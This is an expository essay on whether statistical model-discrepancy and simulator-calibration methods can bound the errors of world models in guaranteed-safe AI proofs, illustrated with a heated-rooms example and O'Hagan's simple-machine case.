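# Can model-discrepancy methods bound the errors of world models used in AI safety guarantees?

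## Why a safety proof depends on the error of its world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for attaching a mathematical proof of safety to an AI system before deploying it. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) named the family and gave it a common definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They wanted stronger assurance than testing can give. Tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but a clean set of tests gives very little confidence about untried prompts and situations, as Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI*, which set out a research programme on these ideas for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A proof can cover infinitely many situations, but it needs a mathematical description of them, called a world model, which can be wrong.

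### Three components and three heated rooms

A guaranteed-safe system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs would affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

A small case from control engineering has all of these parts. In *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), a controller sets the heaters in three neighbouring rooms and must keep every room between 17 and 21 °C. The upper limit is enough to follow the argument. The world model is one equation per room:

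$$T^{i}_{k+1} = T^{i}_{k} + \alpha_1\,(T^{i+1}_{k} + T^{i-1}_{k} - 2T^{i}_{k}) + \alpha_2\,(T_e - T^{i}_{k}) + \alpha_3\,(T_h - T^{i}_{k})\,u_i + w$$

The temperature of room *i* at the next time step equals its current temperature plus heat from the neighbouring rooms, heat exchanged with the outdoors at temperature *T<sub>e</sub>*, heat from a heater at temperature *T<sub>h</sub>* whose output the controller adjusts through *u<sub>i</sub>*, and random noise *w*. The modellers set *T<sub>e</sub>* to −1 °C and *T<sub>h</sub>* to 50 °C, and gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.1 °C.

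The specification is that all three rooms stay in the permitted range for 50 time steps. To prove this, the verifier needs a barrier function, which is a function of the three temperatures that is never negative, is at most some small η where the rooms start, and is at least 1 wherever a room has left the range. If the function's expected value can rise by no more than β per step under the controller, the chance of leaving the range within *N* steps is at most η + β*N*. In the published case, this gives a probability of at least 0.95 that the rooms stay in range. Without the controller, it gives a lower bound of 0, which gives no assurance. The researchers also simulated 500 runs of 100 steps each, and no run left the range. Those runs followed the same equation as the proof, so they check the algebra but provide no evidence about any actual building.

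Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee produced by these three components. The world model may be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. It should model all the future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate them conservatively. An over-approximate model includes more behaviour than the real system is capable of, so a proof about the model also covers the real system. For the three rooms, this might mean replacing the fixed −1 °C with every outdoor temperature between −20 and 40 °C. Where over-approximation isn't feasible, the proof may not cover everything the real system does. And because the requirement concerns how the model relates to the world, no theorem inside the model can establish that the modellers have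 met it.

### Levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models by how they are made and how people can check them. At level 0 there is no explicit world model, only what is implicit in the AI system's training data. At level 1 the world model is a black-box simulator, typically a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next. This is what most machine-learning researchers now mean by "world model". At level 2 a machine-learning system generates causal models, and people check that it gives adequate weight to models that scientists have already proposed. At level 3 human experts audit the causal models in full. At level 4 the modellers prove that their model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws, meaning that it permits everything the laws permit.

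A black-box simulator that predicts well is not enough, because a controller intervenes, and good prediction from past records does not guarantee good prediction of interventions. In the logs of a heated building, the heaters run hardest on the coldest days, so a purely statistical model could associate strong heating with cold rooms. Zou (2026) makes the same point about a self-driving car in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions, but a safety engineer has to know how safety changes when visibility deteriorates. Zou adds that today's learned models often don't include their operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) also concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can enter through observation,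 memory, planning and execution as well.

An expert audit can catch some of these errors. Dalrymple wanted human-audited models to serve as the "root of trust" for certification, and his programme aimed at levels 2 to 4. An auditor who reads the room equation will notice that it holds the outdoor temperature constant. But she needs measurements from the building to tell whether the heat-loss coefficient α₂, which the modellers set to 0.045, should have been 0.06.

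Sound abstraction would ensure by construction that the world model's error doesn't invalidate the safety proof, at least where the relevant physics is tractable. It is much harder to see what a sound abstraction would look like when the model includes people, institutions or other AI systems. There is also disagreement about whether anyone can build good enough world models. One commenter under the online post of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* thought a sufficiently predictive hand-built model was "very likely to be totally unworkable".

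Engineers who certify safety-critical systems have met this problem on a smaller scale. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider a guard, a separate component that checks each action of a self-driving car before the car takes it. Engineers can build the guard by traditional methods and assure it to a high standard, but the guard relies on a model of the surroundings to simulate each action. If machine learning built that model, then on the strict view they describe, nobody can assure its accuracy, because the network is opaque and testing covers only a fraction of the situations it will encounter. They suggest a smaller model as one option. Automatic emergency braking needs only a simple sensor and the dynamics of the vehicle, and engineers can assure it strongly within a narrow domain such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. However, the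 protection is crude, with false alarms and harsh interventions.

ARIA's programme has since moved towards systems that are easier to model, though for other reasons. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled the strand on specialised machine learning because he expected frontier models to acquire the needed abilities anyway, and widened the toolkit for mathematical assurance beyond the control of physical systems. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), makes cybersecurity the initial focus. A program is already a formal object, so a model of it can match it far more closely than an equation can match a building. But the intended applications still include power grids, epidemics, clinical trials and the climate. Ammann says that verification of scientific models with uncertain causal structure may have to aim for consistency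 rather than correctness, which would considerably limit what a proof could show in those cases.

### The gap between the model and the world

In the three-room model, the rooms drift towards the outdoor temperature when the heaters are off. If it is 25 °C outside, they will eventually pass 21 °C, and a controller that can only heat cannot prevent this. If it is −1 °C outside and an open window doubles the rate of heat loss, the equation gives a final room temperature of 16 °C, which is below the permitted range, even with the heaters at the highest setting the model allows. The proof is still correct in both cases, but it applies only to rooms with closed windows in cold weather.

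The equation can have the wrong form as well as the wrong numbers. In the model above, heat flows from the heater in proportion to the difference in temperature. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) describes a similar building, with two rooms that must stay at or below 26 °C, but its heat transfer coefficient switches to a larger value once the temperature difference between a room and its controller exceeds 5 °C. Engineers could prove a controller safe in either model, but the proof would not apply to the other.

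Leave the noise aside for a moment, and let *f(x, u)* be the next temperature that the model predicts from state *x* and control *u*, and *r(x, u)* the temperature that actually follows. The model's error is

$$e(x,u) = r(x,u) - f(x,u)$$

Suppose the verifier proves that *f(x, u)* never exceeds 21 − *m*, leaving a margin of *m* degrees. The real temperature then stays at or below 21 °C if *e(x, u)* ≤ *m* in every situation that arises. Somebody has to establish this inequality by other means, because *r* does not occur in the proof.

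Work in robotics shows that a safety guarantee proved on a model can fail if the proof ignores the model's error. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) compares simple mathematical models of a pendulum and a small wheeled robot with detailed physics simulators of both. Its method estimates the gap between model and simulator as a function of state and control, adds the gap to the simple model and redesigns the controller. With the gap included, the set of states that the controller could provably stay inside became smaller. For the excluded states, the controller designed on the simple model alone had a guarantee that the simulator did not confirm. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the approach to simulators with random behaviour and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

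In both papers, though, the detailed simulator stands in for reality. Researchers can run a simulator as often as they like and in any state, which nobody can do with a power grid or an epidemic. There is also a second gap, between the simulator and the physical machine, which work on robots can never close completely, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026).

Statisticians study such gaps in a field called simulator calibration. Engineers and climate scientists use simulators whose parameters they cannot measure directly, so they estimate those parameters by comparing the simulator's output with real observations. For the three rooms, they would find the heat-loss coefficient that best fits temperature logs. Some difference will remain even at the best value, because the equation leaves out sunlight, draughts and the occupants' body heat. This remaining difference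 is the model discrepancy. Statisticians give it its own term instead of treating it as noise, so that an observation equals the simulator's output plus the discrepancy plus measurement error, and they estimate the discrepancy together with the parameters. The result is a corrected prediction with a statement of how far off it may still be, which looks very much like the missing inequality.

### Three things that go by the name of bound

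Suppose the modellers report that their room model errs by at most 0.4 °C. How useful this is depends on the kind of bound they mean.

It may be a Bayesian credible interval. The modellers began with a prior, a probability distribution over possible errors, updated it on the temperature logs, and now assign a probability of 95% to the error lying within 0.4 °C. The calculation is valid if the prior is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) puts a related dependence into a formula. It considers an overseer who holds many theories of the world, each with a prior weight, and wants to bound the probability that an action does harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is no greater than the largest value, over all theories *i*, of

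$$\frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\; P(\text{harm} \mid i, \text{data}, \text{action})}{\delta\, P(i^{*})}$$

where *i*\* is the true theory and *P(i\*)* its prior weight. Say the true theory had a prior weight of one in a thousand and δ is 0.01. The denominator is then 0.00001, and a theory to which the data leave only one chance in a million, but which predicts certain harm, pushes the bound up to 10%. If the true theory was not on the list at all, there is no bound. The overseer does not know which theory is true, so she doesn't know *P(i\*)* either and has to assume a value for it.

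The 0.4 °C may instead come with a coverage guarantee, which means that 95% of intervals built by the same method contain the true value. Conformal prediction, for example, builds intervals from the sizes of past prediction errors and needs no prior over the form of the error. The guarantee holds on average over cases like those used to build the interval. With one prediction a day, 95% coverage allows about 18 misses a year, and all 18 may fall in the same heatwave, when the limit matters.

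The bound may instead be sound, meaning that it holds in every case its assumptions allow. The modellers might assume closed windows, an outdoor temperature between −10 and 15 °C and a heater of known maximum power, and derive that the error cannot exceed 0.4 °C. This bound involves no probability, and the error never exceeds it while the assumptions hold, but it no longer applies if someone opens a window.

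Credible intervals correspond to Bayesian uncertainty, which is expressed as a probability distribution. Sound bounds correspond to Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single distribution, so the modeller lists the possibilities and the proof has to hold for the worst of them. Sensor noise suits the Bayesian treatment because an engineer can measure it thousands of times. The Knightian treatment is better suited to whether next year's tenants will leave the windows open. A specification can combine the two by requiring that the probability of exceeding 21 °C be at most 5% whatever the tenants do with the windows. Dalrymple asked for a modelling language that handles both kinds of uncertainty, and Ammann keeps that requirement.

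*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows both Bayesian statements and sound bounds, since its world model may be a distribution over models or a set of them. It doesn't provide separately for coverage guarantees, though its definition doesn't exclude them. On its scale of verification methods, Dalrymple counts levels 7 to 9 as the programme's targets. Level 9 requires sound upper bounds on the probability of violating the specification, but level 8 covers estimates with a known rate of convergence. He widened the programme further to include estimates that are only asymptotically correct, provided they are combined with adversarial training. "Guaranteed" therefore covers much more than soundness. These levels rate how reliably a verifier computes a probability inside the world model, so a level 9 proof about the three rooms would still assume that it is always −1 °C outside.

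The error of the world model therefore needs its own bound, and simulator calibration is the most developed statistical method for estimating such errors. Its practitioners learned to use it on engines, reactors and the climate, mostly with priors they could defend and data from conditions close to those they cared about. It is an open question whether the method can bound the error of a world model in an AI safety proof, and if so, for which world models and with which of the three kinds of bound.

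## How calibration estimates model error, and why it needs outside knowledge

Engineers used to calibrate a simulator by adjusting its parameters until the output fitted the measurements, and then predict with the fitted values as though they were correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, wanted to improve on this in two ways. Their predictions would allow for the uncertainty that remains about the fitted parameters, and would correct for the simulator's inadequacy even at the best-fitting values. Most later work on model discrepancy builds on their method, which begins with an equation for each measurement:

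$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the measurement taken under conditions *x<sub>i</sub>*, η is the simulator's output, θ is the set of unknown parameters, ρ is a scale factor, δ is the discrepancy, and ε<sub>i</sub> is measurement noise. For the heated rooms in the previous section, *x* might be the outdoor temperature and the heater setting, and θ the heat-loss coefficient. Later accounts, including O'Hagan's own, usually set ρ to 1, so reality equals the simulator's output plus the discrepancy.

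Noise and discrepancy both separate a measurement from the simulator's output, but only the noise changes when an engineer repeats the measurement under the same conditions. She can average away the noise with a hundred thermometer readings, but the effect of a draughty wall will remain. Wrong or incomplete science contributes to the discrepancy, as do programming bugs and errors in the numerical solution, both of which O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, lists among the sources of simulator error.

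### From measurements to a corrected prediction

One of Kennedy and O'Hagan's cases shows what a statistician has to supply. In 1993 an accident at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia released radioactive material, and investigators made 695 measurements of the ruthenium-106 that settled on the ground. *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (Vaidyanathan, 2014) summarises the set-up. The simulator was a plume model, which predicts how material disperses downwind and settles. The conditions *x* were the distance downwind of the source and the distance from the centre line of the plume. The unknown parameters were the amount released and the speed at which it settled, both on a logarithmic scale. Each had a normal prior whose mean came from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board. Kennedy and O'Hagan calibrated the model on between 10 and 25 of the measurements and used the others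 to check its predictions.

The plume model runs almost instantly, but *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) points out that other simulators take hours or days for a single run. Calibration needs many runs, so statisticians replace a slow simulator with an emulator, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of the simulator's runs. The emulator has its own errors, which are separate from the discrepancy between the simulator and reality.

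The discrepancy also needs a prior, and Kennedy and O'Hagan used a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, so the statistician doesn't have to commit herself to a formula for the discrepancy. She chooses a mean, usually zero, and a covariance rule, which determines how closely the discrepancies under two sets of conditions resemble each other. A common rule for a single condition *x* is

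$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where σ is the typical size of the discrepancy and ℓ is the distance over which it changes appreciably. A large ℓ makes the discrepancy smooth, and a small one lets it vary rapidly.

Bayes' rule then combines the priors with the data *d*, which consist of the measurements and any simulator runs. If φ stands for ρ, the noise variance and the settings of the covariance rules, the joint posterior is

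$$p(\theta,\varphi \mid d) \;\propto\; p(d \mid \theta,\varphi)\;p(\theta)\;p(\varphi)$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood. It is high for a parameter value if the measurements minus the simulator's output at that value look like a typical discrepancy under the prior, plus some noise. A parameter value can therefore have a high posterior probability even though the simulator fits the data poorly, provided that the prior makes errors of that kind likely.

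Kennedy and O'Hagan simplified the computation by estimating φ in two steps. They used the simulator runs to set the emulator's covariance rule, and then the real measurements to set ρ, the noise variance and the discrepancy's covariance rule. They treated these values as known from then on, so the prediction intervals leave out the uncertainty about σ and ℓ, which can be considerable when there are few measurements.

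To predict reality under new conditions *x*\*, the statistician adds the estimated discrepancy to the simulator's output. For given θ and φ, with **r** as the list of leftovers, the discrepancy at *x*\* has a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{r}, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x^*,x^*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

*K* contains the prior covariances between the measured conditions, **k**<sub>\*</sub> contains those between the measured conditions and *x*\*, and λ is the noise variance. The final prediction averages this over the posterior for θ.

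For example, suppose the only measurement is a thermometer reading of 19.4 °C on a day when it is −1 °C outside and the room model predicts 20 °C, so the leftover is −0.6 °C. With σ fixed at 0.5 °C, ℓ at 5 °C of outdoor temperature and the noise standard deviation at 0.1 °C, the estimated discrepancy at −1 °C outside is −0.58 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.10 °C. At 4 °C outside, it is −0.35 °C with a standard deviation of 0.40 °C, because the measurement is less informative there. The 95% interval at 4 °C runs from −1.14 to 0.44 °C. The verifier in the previous section needed a margin *m* that the model's error would not exceed, and the upper end of this interval, 0.44 °C, provides one.

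However, the margin depends heavily on σ. If the statistician had taken σ as 1 °C, the same thermometer reading would have given a margin of 1.20 °C. More measurements would make it possible to estimate σ and the discrepancy itself more precisely, at least for outdoor temperatures near those in the logs. They would not necessarily improve the estimate of θ.

### Why data alone cannot separate the parameter from the discrepancy

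Write ζ(*x*) for the real process. For any parameter value at all, there is a discrepancy function that makes the corrected simulator match reality perfectly:

$$\delta(x) = \zeta(x) - \eta(x,\theta)$$

Even if a statistician had unlimited measurements and knew ζ exactly throughout the measured range, she could still choose any θ and let δ make up the difference. Statisticians call this confounding and describe θ as unidentifiable, which means that the distribution of the observed data does not determine a unique value for it (*Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models*, 2018). Commentators raised the problem as soon as Kennedy and O'Hagan presented their method, according to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018).

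Two explanations can fit the same logs but imply different errors once conditions change. Suppose the logs show that a room at 19 °C, with −1 °C outside, loses 0.3 °C more per time step than the model predicts. The heat-loss coefficient might be 0.06 instead of 0.045, which would account for the whole difference at a 20 °C temperature gap. Or the coefficient might be right, and the equation might omit a constant effect that removes 0.3 °C per step. If it were −21 °C outside and the room were still at 19 °C, the wrong coefficient would cause an error of 0.6 °C per step, while the omitted effect would still cause an error of 0.3 °C. Even with logs from a range of outdoor temperatures, the engineer cannot tell which explanation is right without assuming something about the discrepancy, because the omitted effect could also grow as it gets colder.

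Different combinations of parameters and discrepancy can fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. Collins and colleagues, citing work by Plumlee, say that the discrepancy prior can keep affecting the posterior for the parameters however much data the statistician collects. Normally in Bayesian methods, two people with different priors will come to agree if they see enough data, but here they may never agree about the heat-loss coefficient.

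Some researchers consider the problem less severe. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) cites a study by Arendt and colleagues which found that a smooth discrepancy is enough to identify the parameters, and calls this a mild assumption. Arendt and colleagues also found that it helps to measure several outputs that depend on the same parameters, such as a building's temperature and energy use. But smoothness is still an assumption about the discrepancy, and it only helps if the effect of a wrong parameter doesn't look like a smooth discrepancy too. In the room model it does, because a wrong heat-loss coefficient produces an error that grows steadily with the temperature difference.

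Prediction within the measured range is more reliable because it depends only on the sum of simulator and discrepancy. Tuo and Wu (2018) showed that such predictions can be consistent, meaning that they converge on the real process as measurements accumulate, whether or not the parameter is right. Collins and colleagues cite this work when they report that Kennedy and O'Hagan's framework is still widely considered a gold standard for interpolative prediction. If the weather always resembles that in the logs, the engineer doesn't need to know whether the error comes from the coefficient or a missing effect.

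### The simple machine

The best-known demonstration of all this uses a model with one parameter. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) imagined a machine that turns effort *x* into work. In the ideal case the work is proportional to the effort, so the simulator is a straight line through the origin, η(*x*, θ) = θ*x*, where θ is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction:

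$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}$$

The true efficiency is 0.65, the slope of this curve at the origin, where friction has no effect yet. The true discrepancy is zero there and becomes more negative as effort increases. At an effort of 4 it is −0.43, because an ideal machine would produce 2.6 units of work and the real one produces 2.17.

An analyst who ignores the discrepancy will fit a straight line to the measurements. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of θ for several sample sizes and ranges of effort, with the standard deviation in brackets:

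| Number of measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

One estimate, 0.656, is almost right, but only by luck, and it moves away from the true value with more data from the same range. In the middle column, the estimate hardly changes as the sample grows, but its standard deviation shrinks, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91.

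O'Hagan's other example is closer to a safety problem. An object placed in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives its temperature at time *t* as θ₁*t* exp(−θ₂*t*), but the real temperature is 10*t*(1 + *t*²/10)<sup>−1.5</sup>, which peaks at 12.17 when *t* is 2.24. An analyst who ignores discrepancy and has 91 measurements from times between 0.1 and 1 predicts a peak of 19.42. With 91 measurements between 0.4 and 4, she predicts 11.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the object had to stay below 12, she would be about 97% sure that it did, and she would be wrong. She would make this error without extrapolating, since these measurements come from both before and after the peak.

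Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy term to the simple machine, first with a vague prior, a zero-mean Gaussian process with no information about friction. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, relay the estimates of θ as 0.535 with 31 measurements and 0.533 with 61. These are further from 0.65 than the straight-line estimates for a similar range of effort. However, the posterior is much broader and does not concentrate around the wrong value as the data accumulate. O'Hagan concedes that it still misses the true value.

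The prior partly explains this. If θ is at its true value of 0.65, the discrepancy must fall steadily to −0.43 at an effort of 4, whereas if θ is 0.535, it stays within 0.11 of zero over the same range. A Gaussian process centred on zero makes small discrepancies more probable than large ones, other things being equal, so it favours the wrong slope.

With the vague prior, prediction still works inside the range of the data. The prediction at an effort of 1.5 is correct and improves with more measurements, even though the efficiency estimate is wrong. The straight line on its own fails even within this range. With a slope of 0.565, it predicts 0.85 units of work there, against a true value of 0.91, and more data will not close the gap.

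For the third analysis, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added some knowledge about friction to the prior. They required the discrepancy to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The estimates of θ rose to 0.641 with 31 measurements and 0.638 with 61, close to the true 0.65. The zero-slope requirement probably explains most of the improvement. If the discrepancy is flat at the origin, the slope of the real curve there must equal θ, and measurements at low effort can reveal that slope. The requirement therefore gives θ a physical meaning that neither the straight line nor the data contained.

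Extrapolation is harder than either of these tasks. Suppose all the data come from efforts below 4 and the analyst wants a prediction at 6, where the real machine produces exactly 3 units of work. The straight line with a slope of 0.565 gives 3.39, and using the true efficiency of 0.65 gives a worse prediction of 3.9. Knowing the true efficiency doesn't help at 6 unless the analyst also knows how much work is lost to friction there. Under the vague prior, the interval at 6 is wide and more data from below 4 do not improve it. O'Hagan warns that such intervals may still not be wide enough. The informed prior doesn't solve the problem either, because none of its constraints concerns an effort above 1.5. To extrapolate, the analyst needs good prior knowledge of the discrepancy both inside and outside the range of the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

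Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan give theoretical arguments that their findings from a machine with one parameter are typical of science-based models, and confounding occurs with any simulator that has a free discrepancy function. The success of the informed prior is weaker evidence that the approach generalises, because they wrote the true process themselves and so knew that their constraints were correct. If worn gears took away a tenth of the work at every level of effort, the real curve would have a slope of 0.585 at the origin. An analyst who assumed a flat discrepancy there would then estimate 0.585 with great confidence and mistake it for the ideal efficiency.

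### Choosing a definition of the best parameter

Several later methods remove the ambiguity without asking anyone about friction. L2 calibration, which Tuo and Wu developed, defines the best parameter as the one that minimises the squared difference between simulator and reality over a chosen range Ω:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \int_{\Omega} \big(\zeta(x) - \eta(x,\theta)\big)^2\,dx$$

This value is normally unique, and an analyst with enough data can estimate it as accurately as she likes. But it is set by definition, so it can differ from the true physical value. For the simple machine, with efforts from 0.2 to 4, Li and Xiong calculate that θ\* is 0.566, while the true value is 0.65. In their example of a ball falling through air, the simulator ignores air resistance, and the L2 value for gravitational acceleration is 7.41 m/s², while the true value is 10 m/s².

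The L2 value also depends on Ω. The bottom row of O'Hagan's table, where the data are unlimited, in effect gives the L2 values for three ranges (0.605, 0.565 and 0.529), because fitting a line to evenly spread measurements minimises the same squared difference. If an analyst defines the best parameter over the conditions in her data, it may therefore differ from the one that fits best in the deployment regime, the range of situations in which the AI system will act.

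Orthogonal Gaussian processes, which Plumlee proposed in 2017, put the definition into the prior. They allow only discrepancies that are orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, meaning its rate of change as the parameter varies. For the simple machine that rate is *x*, so the condition is

$$\int_{\Omega} x\,\delta(x)\,dx = 0$$

The discrepancy can then no longer reproduce the effect of a change in θ, which removes the confounding. But setting the derivative of the L2 integral to zero leads to the same condition, so for this machine the method gives the L2 value of θ. The true discrepancy is negative at every positive effort, so its integral cannot be zero. The orthogonal prior therefore rules out both the true discrepancy and the true efficiency.

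None of this is a mistake in the methods. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) uses the term "target parameter values" for the values a method actually estimates, and it starts from the premise that no parameter value makes the model match the physical system for all inputs. Some parameters have no physical counterpart. O'Hagan's second parameter in the heating example describes exponential cooling, but the real object doesn't cool exponentially, so he had to construct a "true" value from the shape of the real curve. Li and Xiong consider the L2 definition perfect for tuning parameters, which modellers adjust only to improve the fit. It is less useful to an engineer who needs the heat-loss coefficient to predict cooling in colder weather. Li and Xiong offer a decomposition that gets closer to the physical value, but it too requires the modeller to fix the average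 discrepancy in advance.

### Who could supply the missing knowledge

For a hand-built physical model, engineers can often supply a good deal of this outside knowledge. Melendez observed in a talk that physicists often have some idea of what is missing from physical models. The engineer who wrote the room equation knows that she left out sunlight, which has no effect at night and never cools a room. She also knows that the discrepancy must be zero when the heater is off, there is no sun, nobody is inside and all temperatures equal the outdoor temperature, because nothing should change under those conditions. Turning up the heater never makes the room colder, so the real temperature is monotonic in the heater setting. Energy is also conserved, so heat that leaves one room through a shared wall must enter the room next door.

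Such knowledge can go into the covariance rule. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, a piece of teaching material for nuclear physicists, does this for a falling ball. Air resistance hardly matters at first and grows as the ball speeds up, so the prior should allow larger discrepancies at later times. The rule is

$$k(x,x') = \bar{c}^{\,2}\,(x x')^{r} \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

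where *x* is now the time since release, on a suitable scale. The discrepancy's standard deviation at time *x* is then *c̄x<sup>r</sup>*. If *r* is 1, the prior allows a tenth as much discrepancy at time 0.1 as at time 1. The modeller doesn't need to know how strong the air resistance is, only that the simulator is more reliable early in the fall, and the data can help to determine *c̄*, *r* and ℓ.

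Researchers can also build the physics into the prior for the model itself. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* uses a probabilistic model that satisfies the simulator's differential equation, and adds a discrepancy term to it. In a simulation study, it recovered the true parameter values of a more complex model from a simplified one and gave more accurate predictions. The simple machine is therefore not the only evidence for structured priors, although here too the researchers had generated the reality they were trying to recover.

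Eliciting a prior, which means questioning experts and turning their answers into a distribution, also helps a safety case by making the assumptions explicit. An auditor can dispute the claim that the discrepancy is flat at zero effort, or send someone to measure it. A default Gaussian process that came with the software is just as much an assumption and, in the simple machine, a worse one, but it gives her much less to dispute or test.

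Li and Xiong, however, describe the constraints in the simple machine as strong quantitative conditions that are not easy to obtain. In the documentation for mogp-emulator, a calibration toolkit, the *Discussion* of why statisticians use discrepancy terms calls assessing discrepancy "a difficult and subtle task". An analyst also cannot avoid the choice of prior by trying several. *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) describes a study in which Ling and colleagues used five forms of discrepancy prior, from a constant to a Gaussian process whose behaviour varies with the conditions, and obtained five different posteriors. An analyst can average over these, but the average covers only the forms that somebody thought to include.

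It is less clear whom to ask for outside knowledge about a learned world model, which is level 1 on the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its parameters are millions or billions of neural network weights, and none of them is a physical quantity such as a heat-loss coefficient. Because all the weights are tuning parameters, with no physical values to recover, confounding does no harm by itself. But physical values are useful because they might carry over to new conditions, and a purely learned model has none.

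Calibration worked for the simple machine because someone knew that its straight-line model left out friction, and knew how friction behaves near zero effort. A neural network has no known omission of this kind. Its errors come from whatever it did not learn from its training data and training process, and there may be no condition, like zero effort, where an expert could say they are zero. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* reports that Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan discussed how hard it may be to elicit prior information for arbitrary black-box computer models, and they had in mind programs that scientists had written.

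An engineer who cannot interpret the network can still put knowledge about the world into the prior. Suppose the network predicts that turning up the heater will make a room 0.2 °C colder. The engineer knows that the real room will not get colder, so the error (real minus predicted temperature) must be at least 0.2 °C greater at the higher setting than at the lower one. This gives a minimum size for the network's error, but a safety proof needs a maximum. Physical limits do give upper bounds, but these are often too loose to be useful. For example, a room cannot get hotter than its 50 °C heater if nothing else warms it, so a prediction of 20 °C is at most 30 °C too low.

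The covariance rule is also hard to specify because it requires a measure of how similar two situations are. For the room, this is the difference in outdoor temperature, and an engineer can say over how many degrees she expects the error to change. The corresponding distance between two camera images, or between two states of a company, is harder to define. One could measure distance in the network's internal representation, but then the rule for how errors spread would depend on the model whose errors are being estimated. Another option is to take the uncertainty directly from the network. Collins and colleagues considered Bayesian neural networks as emulators but left them out of their review, mainly because in many practical settings the networks' uncertainty estimates are not yet as reliable as those of older methods.

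A world model that people can read, as at levels 2 and 3 of the same scale, is a more promising case, even if a machine wrote it. Each omission that an auditor finds in a generated room equation, such as a missing term for sunlight, suggests a sign and a shape for the discrepancy. The audit could therefore produce the discrepancy prior as well as a verdict on the model. This would take a lot of expert time for a large model, and it would work best where the experts have a theory of what is missing, as they do for heat and friction. If the model also has to predict when the tenants will open the windows, an expert may be confident that they do so more often in hot weather, but nothing comparable to a conservation law limits the error in that prediction.

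Without such knowledge, calibration can still correct a model's predictions within the range of its data. Even for the simple machine, a vague prior was enough to do this. How useful this is for a safety guarantee depends on how much of the deployment regime lies within that range.

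## Whether past data can speak for the situations in which the AI will act

A building's temperature logs may stop at −5 °C outdoors, while a guarantee for the whole winter has to cover a night at −21 °C. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (Woody, Ghaffari and Hund, 2019) distinguishes two uses of a calibrated simulator. In interpolative prediction, engineers apply it to conditions like those in their data. In extrapolative prediction, which the −21 °C night would require, they apply it where they have no data and cannot check it directly. The second use is common, because engineers often build a simulator to make up for missing data.

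### How quickly data lose their influence

Suppose a statistician has one exact measurement of the discrepancy and uses the Gaussian process prior from the previous section, with typical size σ and length scale ℓ. At a distance *d* from the measurement, the posterior variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\ell^2}\right)\right)$$

and the estimated discrepancy is the measured one multiplied by exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²). Both quickly return to what the prior assumed:

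| Distance from the measurement | Share of the measured discrepancy in the estimate | Share of the prior variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 length scales | 88% | 22% |
| 1 length scale | 61% | 63% |
| 2 length scales | 14% | 98% |
| 3 length scales | 1% | 99.99% |

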